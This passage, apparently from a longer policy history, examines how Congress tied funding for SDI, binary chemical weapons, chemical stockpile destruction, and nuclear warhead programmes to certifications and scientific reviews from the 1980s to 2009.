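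Now suppose Soviet engineers build a rocket that burns out faster, leaving less time to hit it. Only one interceptor in 20 can reach it in time, so the United States needs 40 of them, at a cost of $60 million. The defence fails the test even if the faster rocket raises the price of a missile to $50 million. The total cost of the system does not affect the result, so a defence costing $80 billion could pass while one costing $5 billion failed.

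This question was sensible in an arms race but hard to answer, because the President would have needed to know the price of weapons the Soviet Union had not yet designed and how well American interceptors would work against them. Section 222 also left the finding to the President, the official most likely to want the system.

### Software that only a war could test

A month after passing section 222, Congress ordered a separate study from its Office of Technology Assessment. The study was to examine whether SDI was technically feasible, whether the system could survive a first strike by an enemy with comparable technology, and whether anyone could write the software. The President did not have to consult the study before certifying.

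The software would have had to detect thousands of missiles and warheads, separate real warheads from decoys, assign weapons to them and check what had been hit. It would have had about half an hour to do this, while the enemy attacked the system itself. Some estimates put the software's length at ten million lines of code or more.

Engineers could test parts of the SDI system and simulate a war, but nobody could launch thousands of missiles at once for practice, or set off nuclear weapons in space to see how the sensors performed. A simulation depends on its designers' assumptions about the enemy, and an enemy tries to do something the designers did not expect. David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985, argued that for these reasons nobody could ever justifiably trust the software.

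*SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software*, which the Office of Technology Assessment published in 1988, reached a similar conclusion. It compared the system with the long-distance telephone network, which became highly dependable only after years of use and correction, whereas a missile defence might be used only once. The office judged that the system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was needed. It also concluded that, on optimistic assumptions, the United States might deploy a first version between 1995 and 2000, and that this version might stop anything from a few to a modest fraction of the attacking warheads. Soviet weapons fired from the ground at its satellites could seriously threaten it. The Pentagon's security review kept much of the detail on countermeasures out of the public edition.

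The "significant probability" was a judgement, much like GRS's one in a million, which the office did not quantify. The office based it on experience with other large programs, none of which had done quite the same job. That experience supports serious doubt about a system that nobody can test under real conditions beforehand, a problem AI developers also face, but it cannot show that the system would fail.

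Programme officials had a technical answer from the Eastport Study Group, a panel of computer scientists advising the SDI office. The panel had argued in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the designers avoided central control. Small groups of weapons could fight almost independently, so a failure in one would not spread, and testing a few groups would give some evidence about the whole system. This improved on the early designs, but if every group ran the same program, one error could disable them all. Kalkar's two shutdown systems had raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

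Supporters also argued that even an imperfect defence could deter an attack by leaving Soviet planners unsure which warheads would get through. That is a reasonable argument about deterrence, but it weakens section 222. A system is survivable under the law if it can still fulfil its mission, so an administration that defines the mission as creating doubt can meet the test with a much less effective system.

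The Heritage Foundation's *The Case for Deploying SDI in the 1990's* (1987), written before the congressional study appeared, recommended deploying the most mature technologies first, in the early to mid-1990s, and adding others later, as the armed forces usually do with new weapons. This approach lets operators correct many weapons as they learn from using them, but they would have learned much less about a missile defence before a war.

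### What stopped deployment

Officials remained confident, promising in the covering letter to the Department of Defense's *1990 Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990) that, with enough support from Congress, the programme would allow the President to make an informed decision on deployment within three years. GAO's *Strategic Defense System* (1990) contradicted this, reporting that the design of the first phase would not be settled until 1991 and that by 1993 the SDI office would not have run an integrated test to show that the entire first phase worked as planned. Completing that phase would cost between $69.6 billion and $87 billion.

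GAO also found that budget cuts for fiscal 1990 would reduce the research available to inform the decision, so Congress was funding less of the work that might supply the proof it had required. Members who opposed deployment may not have minded. A legislature that sets such a condition and also controls the budget for meeting it can turn the condition into a ban.

It is hard to find a decision that the 1988 study changed. It gave opponents a respectable source for their doubts about the software, but Congress had cut the administration's SDI requests every year from the start, and the Democrats' capture of the Senate in 1986 had already strengthened the critics. The programme moved towards Brilliant Pebbles, small interceptors that each carried their own sensors and computer and depended less on central control. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory had been promoting the idea since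 1987, largely to cut costs, so the move may not have been a response to the study.

The end of the Cold War mattered more. In January 1991 President George H.W. Bush changed the programme's goal from stopping a massive Soviet attack to stopping accidental launches and small strikes, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. The Clinton administration closed the SDI office in 1993 and replaced it with one that worked mainly on defences against shorter-range missiles. That year two of the SDI office's former directors defended in print what the country had received for $30 billion, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023) reprints their piece.

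No President ever made the certification. Section 222 may have discouraged an early deployment by giving opponents a standard to cite, but the 1972 treaty with Moscow that banned space-based missile defences was also an obstacle. Congress repealed the section in 1996, so the ground-based interceptors that President George W. Bush began to deploy in 2004 did not have to pass either test.

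## Chemical weapons: production and destruction, 1984–2023

The defence authorization act of November 1985, which set two tests for missile defence, also allowed the Pentagon to buy a new kind of nerve gas weapon on several conditions. Production of the new weapons stopped in 1990. The act ordered the destruction of the old stockpile by September 1994, but this took until 2023.

The United States had made no chemical weapons since 1969. It still had about 30,000 tons of mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs, and the nerve agents sarin and VX, much of it inside rockets and shells. A binary munition keeps two less toxic chemicals apart until someone fires or drops it. In the Army's 155-millimetre artillery shell, the shock of firing broke the barrier between two canisters, and the shell's spin mixed their contents into sarin. The Bigeye, a bomb for Navy and Air Force aircraft, began mixing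 its chemicals after release and sprayed the resulting VX as it fell.

Because soldiers could store and ship the two chemicals separately, an accident at a depot would be much less dangerous. But the weapon had to complete a chemical reaction within seconds, whatever the temperature. It was also expensive. Meselson (1985), in *Issues Regarding Production of New Chemical Weapons*, put the planned purchases at $1.5 billion or more over five years, two-thirds of it for Bigeye.

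### What the production money waited for

Congress set conditions on binary weapons long before it paid for any. A 1975 law, still in the U.S. Code (2024), bars spending on their production unless the President certifies that production is essential to the national interest. A 1983 law also required the Army to make an old shell permanently useless for each new shell or bomb it produced. That law let the Army build a factory and buy shell components, but not fill or assemble any shells before October 1985. As at Kalkar, the builders could spend a good deal before anyone made the main decision.

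In 1984 Congress ordered a bipartisan commission to review the country's chemical weapons and advise on whether to produce binary ones. Walter Stoessel, a retired ambassador, chaired it. According to the letter Reagan (1985) sent to Congress with the commission's report, the eight members met for two months, heard more than 75 people and agreed that the existing stockpile was not an effective deterrent and that binary weapons would be safer and more credible. Two Democratic senators, Carl Levin and Edward Kennedy, were unimpressed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Chemical Weapons Urged by Reagan Panel*, Kennedy complained that the report was not "authoritative", and Stoessel admitted that the panel had felt short of time, since the White House had not appointed all its members until mid-March.

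This was a parallel review. Congress had refused to fund production for three years in a row, so no money was being held back until the commission reported. The report probably helped Reagan's supporters when Congress approved some money a few months later, but Reagan wanted the weapons and had chosen the reviewers.

The U.S. Congress attached a condition to the new money involving the European allies, on whose territory the weapons would most likely be used. *Public Law 99-145* (1985) required the President to certify that he had a plan for deploying binary weapons and had consulted NATO members about it. An appropriations act passed the following month set a stricter condition, that NATO itself adopt a force goal (a target the alliance sets for one member's forces) calling on the United States to modernize its chemical weapons with binary munitions.

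The White House (1986) described how NATO did this. The allies' ambassadors, meeting as the Defence Planning Committee, adopted the goal on 15 May 1986, and their defence ministers "noted" the decision a week later. In June NATO's senior military representatives took note of a briefing on the deployment plan, subject to some countries' earlier reservations. Reagan (1986) made the certification on 29 July. The law had named the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, and he explained that the council had acted "constituted as the Defense Planning Committee", an arrangement that excluded France. In November Congress passed a technical amendment meant to replace the council's name with the committee's.

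The procedure met the condition even though no ally agreed to have the weapons on its soil. The allies only had to refrain from blocking an American purchase. Congress could have required a host country's written consent, which would have been much harder to get and might have ended the programme.

The 1985 act delayed final assembly further by forbidding it before October 1987. After that, the President had to certify that the weapons were necessary, that they met their performance and safety specifications, and that a plan for destroying the old stockpile was ready to begin. Assembly could then start only after another 60 days. The two components of each weapon also had to be stored in different states. The Army began producing complete artillery shells in Arkansas in December 1987, but Bigeye was not ready.

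### Testing a bomb in two halves

The Pentagon could not drop a working Bigeye bomb over a test range because it would have sprayed real nerve agent. Instead, aircraft dropped bombs containing a harmless substitute, while an Army laboratory in Maryland mixed the real chemicals in closed equipment. The Pentagon had to combine the results of these separate tests to estimate how often the whole weapon would work.

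Trust between the Pentagon and Congress was already poor. Critics in Congress learned of a failed January 1984 test of the Bigeye bomb only just before a House debate in May. GAO's *Reporting on Chemical Testing of the Bigeye Binary Chemical Bomb* (1984) recommended that the Pentagon classify Bigeye as a major programme, which would have required fuller reporting, but the Pentagon did not agree. GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1986) then found that the bomb did not meet its technical specifications and that the criteria for passing were ambiguous. It advised the Pentagon to stop flight tests until the bomb met the specifications.

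Congress responded with several restrictions in *Public Law 99-661* (1986). The Pentagon could not spend that year's procurement money on the bomb before October 1987 or complete the final assembly of any bombs before October 1988. It also could not spend another $90 million, for production facilities, until the President certified that producing the bomb was in the interests of national security and that the factories' design, planning and environmental requirements had been satisfied. The act also required the Pentagon to let GAO monitor the flight tests. But the money did not depend on the tests, and the President did not have to certify that the bomb worked.

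So many of the first ten bombs failed that the Pentagon suspended the flight tests. In June 1987, before they resumed, GAO warned that too many conditions varied from one run to the next, including the wind, the height of the drop, the type of aircraft and the number of bombs. The Pentagon rejected most of these criticisms, left the test plan unchanged and dropped another 48 bombs between August and December. GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1988) reports that nobody could determine why a run with three bombs had covered a smaller area than a run with one. Only 18 of the 58 bombs produced results usable for judging accuracy.

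The original plan for the laboratory tests required the bomb to produce sufficiently pure VX from 5 to 30 seconds after mixing began. In January 1987 the Pentagon added the words "at any time", so a bomb that reached the required purity for one second could pass. The Pentagon called this a clarification, but GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1989) treated it as a change and pointed out that a pilot would need to know when the bomb would reach that purity. The Pentagon had also relabelled some failures as "no-tests", which removed them from the count.

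The Pentagon ran one additional test to find out whether pressure could burst or disable the bomb, and the bomb passed. This is very little evidence, because a bomb with a one in five chance of bursting would still pass a single test 80 per cent of the time, and five in a row about a third of the time. The Pentagon also commissioned a review of published research to show that the VX would not catch fire inside the bomb. Yet in four of six laboratory tests that began at high temperatures, the mixture had reached or passed the temperature at which pure VX ignites by itself.

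The Pentagon put Bigeye's overall reliability at 0.79, assuming that a bomb produced lethal agent whenever its mixing system worked. The laboratory results did not support that assumption. Bigeye's managers later disowned most of the reliability data in their 1987 report, after finding that a former official had selected figures that made the programme look good. About twenty years later, GAO accused another agency of helping cargo scanners pass their tests.

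President Reagan nevertheless certified in January 1988 that Bigeye was in the national interest, which released the $90 million. The certification was lawful even if all of GAO's criticisms were correct.

The Pentagon replied that laboratory measurements of purity were a good enough guide to how toxic the VX would be, and that nobody had seen a bomb catch fire in the flight tests. However, those tests had not been designed to detect fire, and in some of them the substitute chemicals did not react, so they produced little heat. Of the 20 findings in GAO's classified report on the flight tests, the Pentagon accepted four, partly accepted nine and rejected seven.

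Some of the best support for GAO came from the armed forces. The Navy's own test organization concluded in June 1988 that Bigeye had spread enough liquid on the ground but had failed on accuracy and reliability, according to GAO's flight-test report, *Bigeye Bomb* (1989). It advised against further flight tests until the chemical problems were solved. The Air Force wanted to deliver the bomb at higher speed, but that would heat the bomb, and heat spoiled the VX. At the request of the Pentagon's inspector general, GAO asked four outside experts, including a retired admiral and a former Pentagon testing official, to review the dispute, and they sided with GAO.

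The authorization act for fiscal 1989 now tied the money to performance by barring even limited production until the Pentagon held another round of flight tests in 1990 and GAO certified the results. Bigeye's critics had probably needed this condition in 1986, though giving GAO control over the release of funds raised the constitutional problem in *Bowsher*.

The courts never had to consider it, because the programme ended first. By November 1989 President George H.W. Bush had asked for plans to modernize a binary stockpile at "significantly reduced levels", according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Plans for Modernizing a Substantially Reduced Binary Stockpile* (1989). In June 1990 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Artillery shell production was also short of an ingredient that two American chemical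 companies had refused to sell to the Army. Bigeye never reached full production. GAO's work delayed it and made it harder to defend, but the end of the Cold War removed the reason for buying it.

### Burning and neutralizing

The Army planned to burn the old stockpile. Machines behind thick walls would take each weapon apart and drain it. One furnace would burn the liquid agent, and others would burn the explosives and heat the metal until no agent remained. Filters and scrubbers would clean the exhaust.

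Neutralization destroys the liquid agent with a chemical reaction instead of a furnace. Workers mix mustard with hot water, or a nerve agent with a hot caustic solution, to break the molecules apart. This produces a large amount of liquid that is far less poisonous but still hazardous, so it needs a second treatment. The process runs at much lower temperatures than a furnace, and operators can hold the liquid in a tank and test it before sending it on. An incinerator, by contrast, releases exhaust continuously, so a monitor may detect a problem only after some of the gas has gone up the stack.

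Congress restricted the burning programme early on. A 1987 law, included in the statutory notes collected by Justia, stopped the Army from building disposal plants on the mainland until the Defense Secretary certified that the Army's plan included an evaluation of other technologies, a full-scale trial of the chosen technology and maximum protection for public health. The law exempted money for evaluating and developing technology, so the Army could still pay for the work needed to meet the condition. In 1988 Congress also barred most mainland plants from testing their equipment until a trial on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific had succeeded.

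Congress moved the programme's deadline from 1994 to 1997, then to 1999, and in 1992 to the end of 2004. The programme was already ten years behind schedule when Congress first stopped an incinerator in favour of another method.

### The incinerators that had to wait

By then residents near several depots were organizing against incineration. The Office of Technology Assessment examined the alternatives at the request of Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky. The Blue Grass depot in his state held sarin and VX rockets close to the town of Richmond. Kentucky's other senator, Mitch McConnell, sat on the Appropriations Committee and took up the residents' cause.

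The result was section 8065 of the defence appropriations in Public Law 104-208, which President Clinton signed in September 1996. It barred the government from obligating money to build an incinerator at Blue Grass or at Pueblo, Colorado, until 180 days after the Defense Secretary had reported to Congress on how well each alternative worked and whether it could meet safety and environmental requirements. This was a delivery condition, so the Secretary could have started building incinerators six months after delivering the report even if it had found that every alternative worked well and could meet those requirements.

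Two other parts of the section made that less likely, one by reserving money to demonstrate at least two alternatives and the other by requiring a manager who had never been in charge of the incineration programme. Unlike the warhead clause of 2003, the section funded the development of alternatives. It also barred spending on even a study of moving the weapons to another storage site, which ruled out sending them to the incinerator in Utah.

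In 1998 Congress added a finding condition for the alternatives to incineration. Before the Pentagon could award a contract for a pilot plant, a senior Pentagon official had to certify that the technology was as safe and cost-effective as incineration. The technology also had to be able to finish destroying the weapons by the date incineration would finish or by the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline of April 2007, whichever was later. The official had to consult the National Research Council but did not need its approval.

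The new programme, the Assembled Chemical Weapons Assessment, brought residents, state regulators and Pentagon staff together to write the criteria for judging proposals. A dozen companies or teams applied. The programme had enough money to demonstrate three technologies in 1999, and Congress then ordered it to try three more. Two of the six failed. One was a plasma torch meant to destroy the weapons with intense heat, and the other used sodium dissolved in ammonia. Neutralization performed well when followed by either bacteria that digest the leftover liquid or supercritical water oxidation, which breaks it down with very hot water under high pressure.

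In 1999 the National Research Council reviewed the proposals and concluded that the basic chemistry could destroy the agents, but that nobody had yet shown a complete plant working. It thought the alternatives were unlikely to meet the treaty deadline without an extraordinary national effort. Its later reviews were favourable to using neutralization and bacteria on Pueblo's mustard. They also warned that salt could clog the high-pressure reactors and that the liquid could corrode them.

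The Pentagon chose neutralization followed by bacterial treatment for Pueblo in 2002, and neutralization followed by supercritical water oxidation for Blue Grass in 2003. The Pueblo plant began operating in 2016. Together with other equipment there, it destroyed about 780,000 mustard shells and mortar rounds, the last on 22 June 2023. The Blue Grass plant began destroying nerve agent in January 2020, and the depot's last rocket was destroyed on 7 July 2023.

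The finished plants differed somewhat from the design that residents had supported. X-rays had shown that some of the mustard in Blue Grass's old shells had turned solid, which made it hard to drain, so the programme added armoured chambers that heat a whole shell until it explodes. Pueblo later used similar chambers. At Blue Grass, managers also abandoned supercritical water oxidation and shipped the neutralized liquid elsewhere for disposal.

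The two plants cost more than $10 billion, and the whole destruction programme eventually cost about $40 billion. *Cost Estimates for Demilitarization and Production* records a mid-1980s Army estimate of about $1.7 billion to build and run plants at every storage site, so both methods cost far more than the Army had expected.

### The risk of waiting

The Army mainly argued that stored nerve gas rockets posed a constant danger. Old rockets leak, their propellant deteriorates, and an earthquake, a lightning strike or a plane crash could release nerve gas over a town. In 1994 the National Research Council advised the Army to proceed promptly with disposal, because existing analyses indicated that storage posed at least as great a yearly risk to the public as disposal did. The Army had also already tested its disposal method on live weapons. By January 2012 it had destroyed about 90 per cent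 of the stockpile, mostly by burning, without any known deaths among the public.

Craig Williams, the Vietnam veteran who led the Kentucky campaign, and his allies accepted that the weapons had to be destroyed, but they objected to an incinerator stack that could release dioxins and traces of nerve agent near homes and a school. They pointed to leaks and shutdowns at the Army's incinerators and asked why residents should accept such a plant when operators could test the waste from neutralization before releasing it. They also argued that the Army had underestimated the delay its plan would cause, since a state government that opposed the plan could withhold permits and residents could sue.

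The disagreement is partly about which delays to count. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year of storage carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, while incineration carries a 5 in 10,000 chance over the life of the plant and neutralization half that. Waiting 11 years for neutralization then adds 11 in 10,000 to the storage risk and takes only 2.5 in 10,000 off the disposal risk, so the Army is right to prefer incineration. But if lawsuits and permits would have delayed the incinerator by ten years, choosing neutralization adds only one year of storage, a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the campaigners' preference for neutralization is correct.

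The risks differed between the two depots. Mustard evaporates slowly, so an accident at Pueblo, Colorado, would probably have stayed near the depot, while sarin from the Kentucky depot could have drifted into Richmond. The case for waiting was therefore stronger in Colorado, although the demand to wait was strongest in Kentucky. Neither depot had a disaster, but a few decades without one is weak evidence about an accident that might happen once in a thousand years.

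Section 8065 probably stopped the Army from building incinerators at these two depots, but it caused only part of the delay. The Pentagon had chosen the replacement technologies by early 2003, and incinerators in Alabama, Oregon and Arkansas began burning weapons between 2003 and 2005. Most of the extra time at Pueblo and Blue Grass came after that choice, while engineers redesigned the plants and the Pentagon cut or held back the plants' funding in 2004 and 2005. Congress moved the legal deadline again in 2015, from the end of 2017 to the end of 2023, according to CustomsMobile. Neutralization went faster in Maryland, where the Army used it to destroy a stock of mustard agent by 2005, though that agent was in bulk containers without explosives.

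A legislature that delays destroying a dangerous stockpile until a better method is available could reduce the storage risk by funding the replacement plant in advance and setting a deadline for choosing the method. Congress tried to set such a deadline in the 1998 law, which called for a pilot plant contract by 30 December 1999, but the Pentagon was still demonstrating technologies in 2000.

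## Nuclear warheads and long-range strike, 1992–2009

Congress set its strictest post-Cold War limit on American nuclear weapons work without asking any scientists to review the question. Section 507 of Public Law 102-377, the energy and water appropriations act for fiscal 1993, stopped nuclear tests until July 1993. After that, money from any act could pay for a test only if the section permitted it. Senator Mark Hatfield had proposed this rule in August 1992, according to the Congressional Record. Before any test, the President had to send Congress a report and wait 90 days, during which Congress could block the tests by joint resolution, which *Chadha* allows. The section also allowed no more than 15 tests, and none after September 1996 unless another country tested.

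George H.W. Bush's administration had objected even to a one-year pause, arguing in a *Statement of Administration Policy* that it would postpone safety improvements. When Bush signed the act in October, he promised to seek a new law allowing a modest number of tests. He probably signed it partly because it also paid for a huge particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and an election was a month away. Bill Clinton won the election, extended the pause in July 1993 and never sent Congress the report required before testing could restart. If Bush had won, he could have met that condition by sending the report, and some tests would probably have gone ahead.

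The U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* still contains the ban on later tests, but the ban's exception took effect when India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After that, Clinton and George W. Bush kept the moratorium as a matter of policy.

In the following years Congress asked scientists about three weapons that it never paid to deploy: a nuclear bomb for destroying bunkers, a new warhead that would need no test, and a submarine missile with conventional warheads. In each case, the review may have caused Congress's decision, given legislators a respectable reason for a decision they had already made, or come out too late to do either. The dates of the votes, the reasons legislators gave at the time, and whether anyone who read the review changed sides all help to distinguish these possibilities. It also helps to ask what Congress would probably have done if the reviewers had reached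 the opposite conclusion.

### A bomb for bunkers

A nuclear weapon that explodes on the surface sends much of its energy into the air. Exploding it a few metres underground sends far more of the energy into the ground as a shock wave, which can crush a buried bunker. According to Sandia laboratory figures in *Nuclear Earth Penetrator Weapons* (Medalia, 2003), a 1,000-kiloton bomb on the surface does about as much damage to buried targets as a 63-kiloton bomb at one metre, a 33-kiloton bomb at five metres or a 25-kiloton bomb at ten. The first metre of depth cuts the yield needed by a factor of about 16, while going from five metres to ten cuts it by only about a quarter.

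The United States already had one nuclear earth-penetrating bomb, the B61-11, but it could not survive hitting some types of ground. The Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator was to be an existing bomb in a stronger case. For fiscal 2003 the George W. Bush administration requested $15 million to begin a three-year study of it.

Supporters argued that hostile governments had learned to protect targets from American conventional bombs by burying them. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that there were more than 1,400 known or suspected strategic underground facilities worldwide. Opponents replied that American forces could disable many bunkers by attacking their entrances, air supply or electricity, and that others were too deep for any bomb to reach or had not been found. They also feared that a nuclear weapon with an everyday military purpose would make nuclear war more likely and give other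 countries a reason to build their own.

The House supported the study. It voted 243 to 172 against Representative Edward Markey's attempt to bar the funding, and asked for a National Academy of Sciences report on what such weapons would do to civilians. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to remove the funding and require a report from the Pentagon and the Energy Department. The compromise in *107th Congress Public Law 314* kept the programme and ordered both reports, but made funding conditional on only one of them.

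Section 3146 barred the Energy Department from obligating fiscal 2003 money for the penetrator until 30 days after the armed services committees received a report from the Defense Secretary. The report had to cover:

- the military requirements for the bomb;
- the policy for using it;
- the types of target it was meant for;
- how well conventional weapons could destroy the same targets.

This was a delivery condition. The Academy study, which section 1033 gave the Pentagon 180 days to submit, was only a parallel review.

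*Congress Approves Nuclear 'Bunker Buster' Research* (Kucia, 2002) reports that Ellen Tauscher, a California Democrat who opposed the bomb, thought the Pentagon report would restore Congress's oversight. The Pentagon delivered the report late, which delayed the start of the study until May 2003, when the fiscal year had less than five months left. NNSA spent $6.1 million of the $15 million that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bunker Busters*.

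NNSA could do little about this, because the frozen money was in the Energy Department's budget but the Pentagon had to write the report. This made the clause harder to satisfy than the one on Advanced Concepts a year later, which NNSA could meet by writing its own report. But it didn't make anyone examine the bomb more critically, because the Pentagon wanted the bomb too.

Congress could instead have tied the money to the Academy study, which was due at the end of May 2003 but wasn't published until April 2005. Withholding the money until the study was delivered would have frozen it for nearly all of the three years NNSA had planned for its work, whatever the Academy concluded.

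### What the Academy found

The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) confirmed that exploding a weapon a few metres underground cuts the yield needed to destroy a deep, hardened target by a factor of 15 to 25. A bomb of 12 to 20 kilotons exploded underground could thus destroy a target that would need 300 kilotons exploded at the surface. Penetrating three metres achieves most of this reduction, and trying to go deeper increases the risk that the impact will wreck the bomb.

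But no such bomb can go deep enough to contain the explosion. For the same yield and weather, a bomb exploding a few metres down would cause practically as many casualties as one on the surface, so any reduction in casualties has to come from using a lower-yield bomb. The committee estimated that an attack near a city could cause from thousands to more than a million casualties, and an attack in a rural area from hundreds to several hundred thousand. The ranges are wide because casualties depend on the yield, the wind and the number of people nearby.

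In a city, a penetrating bomb would cause a tenth to half as many casualties as a surface bomb with 25 times the yield. Casualties would fall by less than the yield partly because the area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield. Dividing the yield by 25 shrinks that area by a factor of only about 8.5.

The committee also examined using the bomb to burn up stored chemical or biological weapons. The bomb would have to explode inside the storage chamber. In an attack on a chemical weapons plant, the nuclear explosion would probably kill many more civilians than the escaping chemicals, but with biological weapons the two death tolls could be similar.

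Congress had not asked the National Research Council committee whether the country should have the bomb, and both sides could use its report. *Many Deaths Still Expected With Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons* (2005), a news account of the report's release, emphasized the estimate of up to a million deaths or more. Supporters could point to the committee's first conclusion, that many of the more important buried targets were beyond the reach of conventional penetrating weapons and only nuclear weapons could threaten them.

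If Congress had made funding depend on a scientific finding, the wording of that condition would have determined whether the money was released. Based on the same scientific report, the money would have been released if Congress had required a finding that the bomb could threaten targets no conventional weapon could reach, but would have stayed frozen if Congress had required a finding that it could destroy a bunker near a city without mass casualties.

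### The bomb loses its money first

Congress had been turning against the penetrator well before the Academy finished its review. It halved the fiscal 2004 request to $7.5 million and barred the Energy Department from starting engineering development without specific authorization. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had insisted that the project was a study, "nothing more and nothing less". But the next budget showed a possible cost of $484.7 million over five years if the project went into development. NNSA's head, Linton Brooks, said that the law required five-year projections and that the later figures were placeholders. Tauscher took them as evidence of a clear intention to develop the weapon.

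The fiscal 2005 authorization act approved the full request of $27.6 million, after both chambers rejected amendments to remove it. The appropriations act, passed in late 2004, provided no money, and NNSA had to stop work. The Academy's report appeared about five months later, so it cannot have caused this decision.

The report could still have affected the next budget decision, since the administration asked for $4 million for NNSA in fiscal 2006. The House refused in May 2005, a month after the report came out. The Senate approved the money on 1 July, after voting down Senator Dianne Feinstein's attempt to delete it. Both chambers had the casualty estimates but reached opposite decisions. The House appropriators, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, said they refused partly because the bomb threatened public and congressional support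 for nuclear work they considered more useful.

In October NNSA dropped the request, and Congress gave the Pentagon $4 million to study a conventional penetrator instead. The estimate of a million deaths may have made officials less willing to keep fighting for a small sum. But the House subcommittee that controlled the money had blocked it two years running, which is probably enough to explain why officials gave up. If the Academy had found that the bomb would harm few civilians, opponents would still have argued that it encouraged other countries to seek nuclear weapons, and the House would probably have voted the same way.

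### Certifying a warhead without a test

In late 2004 Congress took $9 million from Advanced Concepts and used it to start the Reliable Replacement Warhead. David Hobson, who had opposed both earlier programmes, was the main sponsor. He hoped sturdier warheads would let the country keep fewer of them and close some of its ageing factories.

A modern warhead explodes in two stages. In the first, chemical explosives squeeze a hollow plutonium core, called the pit, until a nuclear chain reaction starts. The energy from this stage ignites the second, which produces most of the explosion. If the first stage is too weak, the second may fizzle. Before 1992, designers could check a warhead design by exploding one. Since then, the laboratories have relied on records of old tests, experiments without a nuclear explosion, and computer models. Officials use this evidence to certify that the weapons are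 safe and reliable.

The laboratories compare the margin with the uncertainty. In an invented example, the first stage must produce at least 100 units of energy to ignite the second, and the models predict 130, give or take 15. The margin is 30, twice the uncertainty, so the warhead should work even if the prediction is somewhat wrong. Suppose that ageing and replacement parts reduce the prediction to 120 and raise the uncertainty to 20. The margin is then 20, the same as the uncertainty, and the laboratories have little reason for confidence.

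A new warhead could have a larger margin. If the models predict 160 units, the margin is 60. But nobody has exploded this design, so the uncertainty might be 20 or 60. The technical dispute over the replacement warhead was largely about how anyone could determine that uncertainty.

NNSA was keeping the old warheads working by replacing worn parts with copies as close as possible to the originals, but it worried that small differences between old and new parts would accumulate. Brooks said that Cold War designers, trying to save weight, had worked "very close to performance cliffs". Missiles now carried fewer warheads, so each could be heavier, and the new designers could use the extra weight to increase the margin against failure. They also promised to stay close to designs that had already worked in tests.

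Critics thought the old warheads were the safer choice because engineers had spent decades finding and correcting their faults. They expected a new design to have faults of its own, and a serious one might create pressure for the tests that the programme was supposed to make unnecessary. A JASON study of November 2006 supported their case, finding that most types of pit should last at least 100 years, compared with NNSA's previous estimate of at least 45 to 60. Even Barry Hannah, who chaired the replacement warhead's project group, was confident in the refurbished version of the submarine warhead that the new design was meant to replace. A few people distrusted both approaches and wanted to resume testing.

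### "Not yet assured"

Two laboratory teams competed to design the first replacement warhead. By February 2006 both were fully confident that their designs would not need a nuclear test. In November a joint council of the Pentagon and the Energy Department declared the approach feasible. In March 2007 NNSA announced that the council had chosen Livermore's design, mainly because it was closer to designs that had been tested successfully.

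In May 2006 the House Appropriations Committee told NNSA to have JASON evaluate the designs and the premise that the country could design, build, certify and deploy a new warhead without a nuclear test. The committee's direction accompanied a bill that never became law, because Congress funded most of fiscal 2007 through a continuing resolution, but NNSA commissioned the study anyway. The committee had also proposed withholding $25 million from the programme until the Energy Department produced a plan to reorganize the weapons factories, but Congress never enacted that restriction either. The law did not make any of the warhead's funding conditional on JASON's review.

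JASON's unclassified summary reached Congress on 28 September 2007. It concluded that certification was "not yet assured" and that the plan for it needed more work. Scientists did not yet understand well enough how some of the warhead's new security features, including technology to make a stolen weapon useless, would behave. JASON also wanted NNSA to ensure that new manufacturing methods would not harm the warhead's performance. It recommended a broad team of reviewers with the power to set the designers formal tests, and an outside organization to check periodically whether the reviewers were doing their job.

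NNSA presented the JASON report as good news. Thomas D'Agostino, who had succeeded Brooks, was pleased that JASON felt his agency was "on the right track", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work*. NNSA said the report showed that its approach, with some more research and review, could establish that the warhead needed no test. Hobson and Peter Visclosky, the Indiana Democrat who now chaired the subcommittee, said independent experts had again raised serious questions.

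NNSA's reading was selective but not false. JASON had found nothing that ruled out certification, and it had listed work that might achieve it. But JASON's conclusions were much more cautious than the design teams' claim of full confidence. D'Agostino argued that NNSA could answer JASON's questions only if Congress paid for the research. Visclosky wanted the answers before Congress considered going ahead, but the House had already voted to remove the money for that research.

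### Whether JASON changed the vote

Visclosky's subcommittee removed the $88.8 million request on 23 May 2007, and the full committee agreed on 6 June. The House passed the bill on 17 July by 312 votes to 112, more than two months before it received JASON's findings.

The committee's objections were mostly about policy. It wanted the administration to explain what American nuclear weapons were now for, how many the country needed, and what the new programme would cost through 2030. It also thought it contradictory to build new warheads while telling other countries to give up their nuclear ambitions. A study of warhead physics could not have answered these objections. The committee called the missing plans "a necessary condition" for further money, as a warning about how it would vote. In August, Feinstein introduced a bill to write a similar condition into law, barring funding for the warhead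 from fiscal 2008 to 2010 until the President sent Congress two reviews of nuclear policy. Congress did not pass it.

JASON may have had more influence on the Senate. In July the Senate Appropriations Committee had recommended $66 million to complete a study of the warhead's design and cost. In December, with JASON's summary available, the two chambers agreed to give NNSA nothing for the study. The summary may have helped the House prevail, but the official explanation was that the country first needed a new assessment of its nuclear strategy. The committees negotiating the authorization bill had the same summary that month and still approved $66 million. A more favourable report would not have answered the House's main objection, but it would have deprived the House of a technical argument, and the Senate might then have saved part of the money.

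The programme's funding, in millions of dollars, was as follows:

| Fiscal year | NNSA request | NNSA received | Navy request | Navy received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0 | 9.0 | – | – |
| 2006 | 9.4 | 24.8 | – | – |
| 2007 | 27.7 | 35.8 | – | – |
| 2008 | 88.8 | 0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| 2009 | 10.0 | 0 | 23.3 | 0 |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

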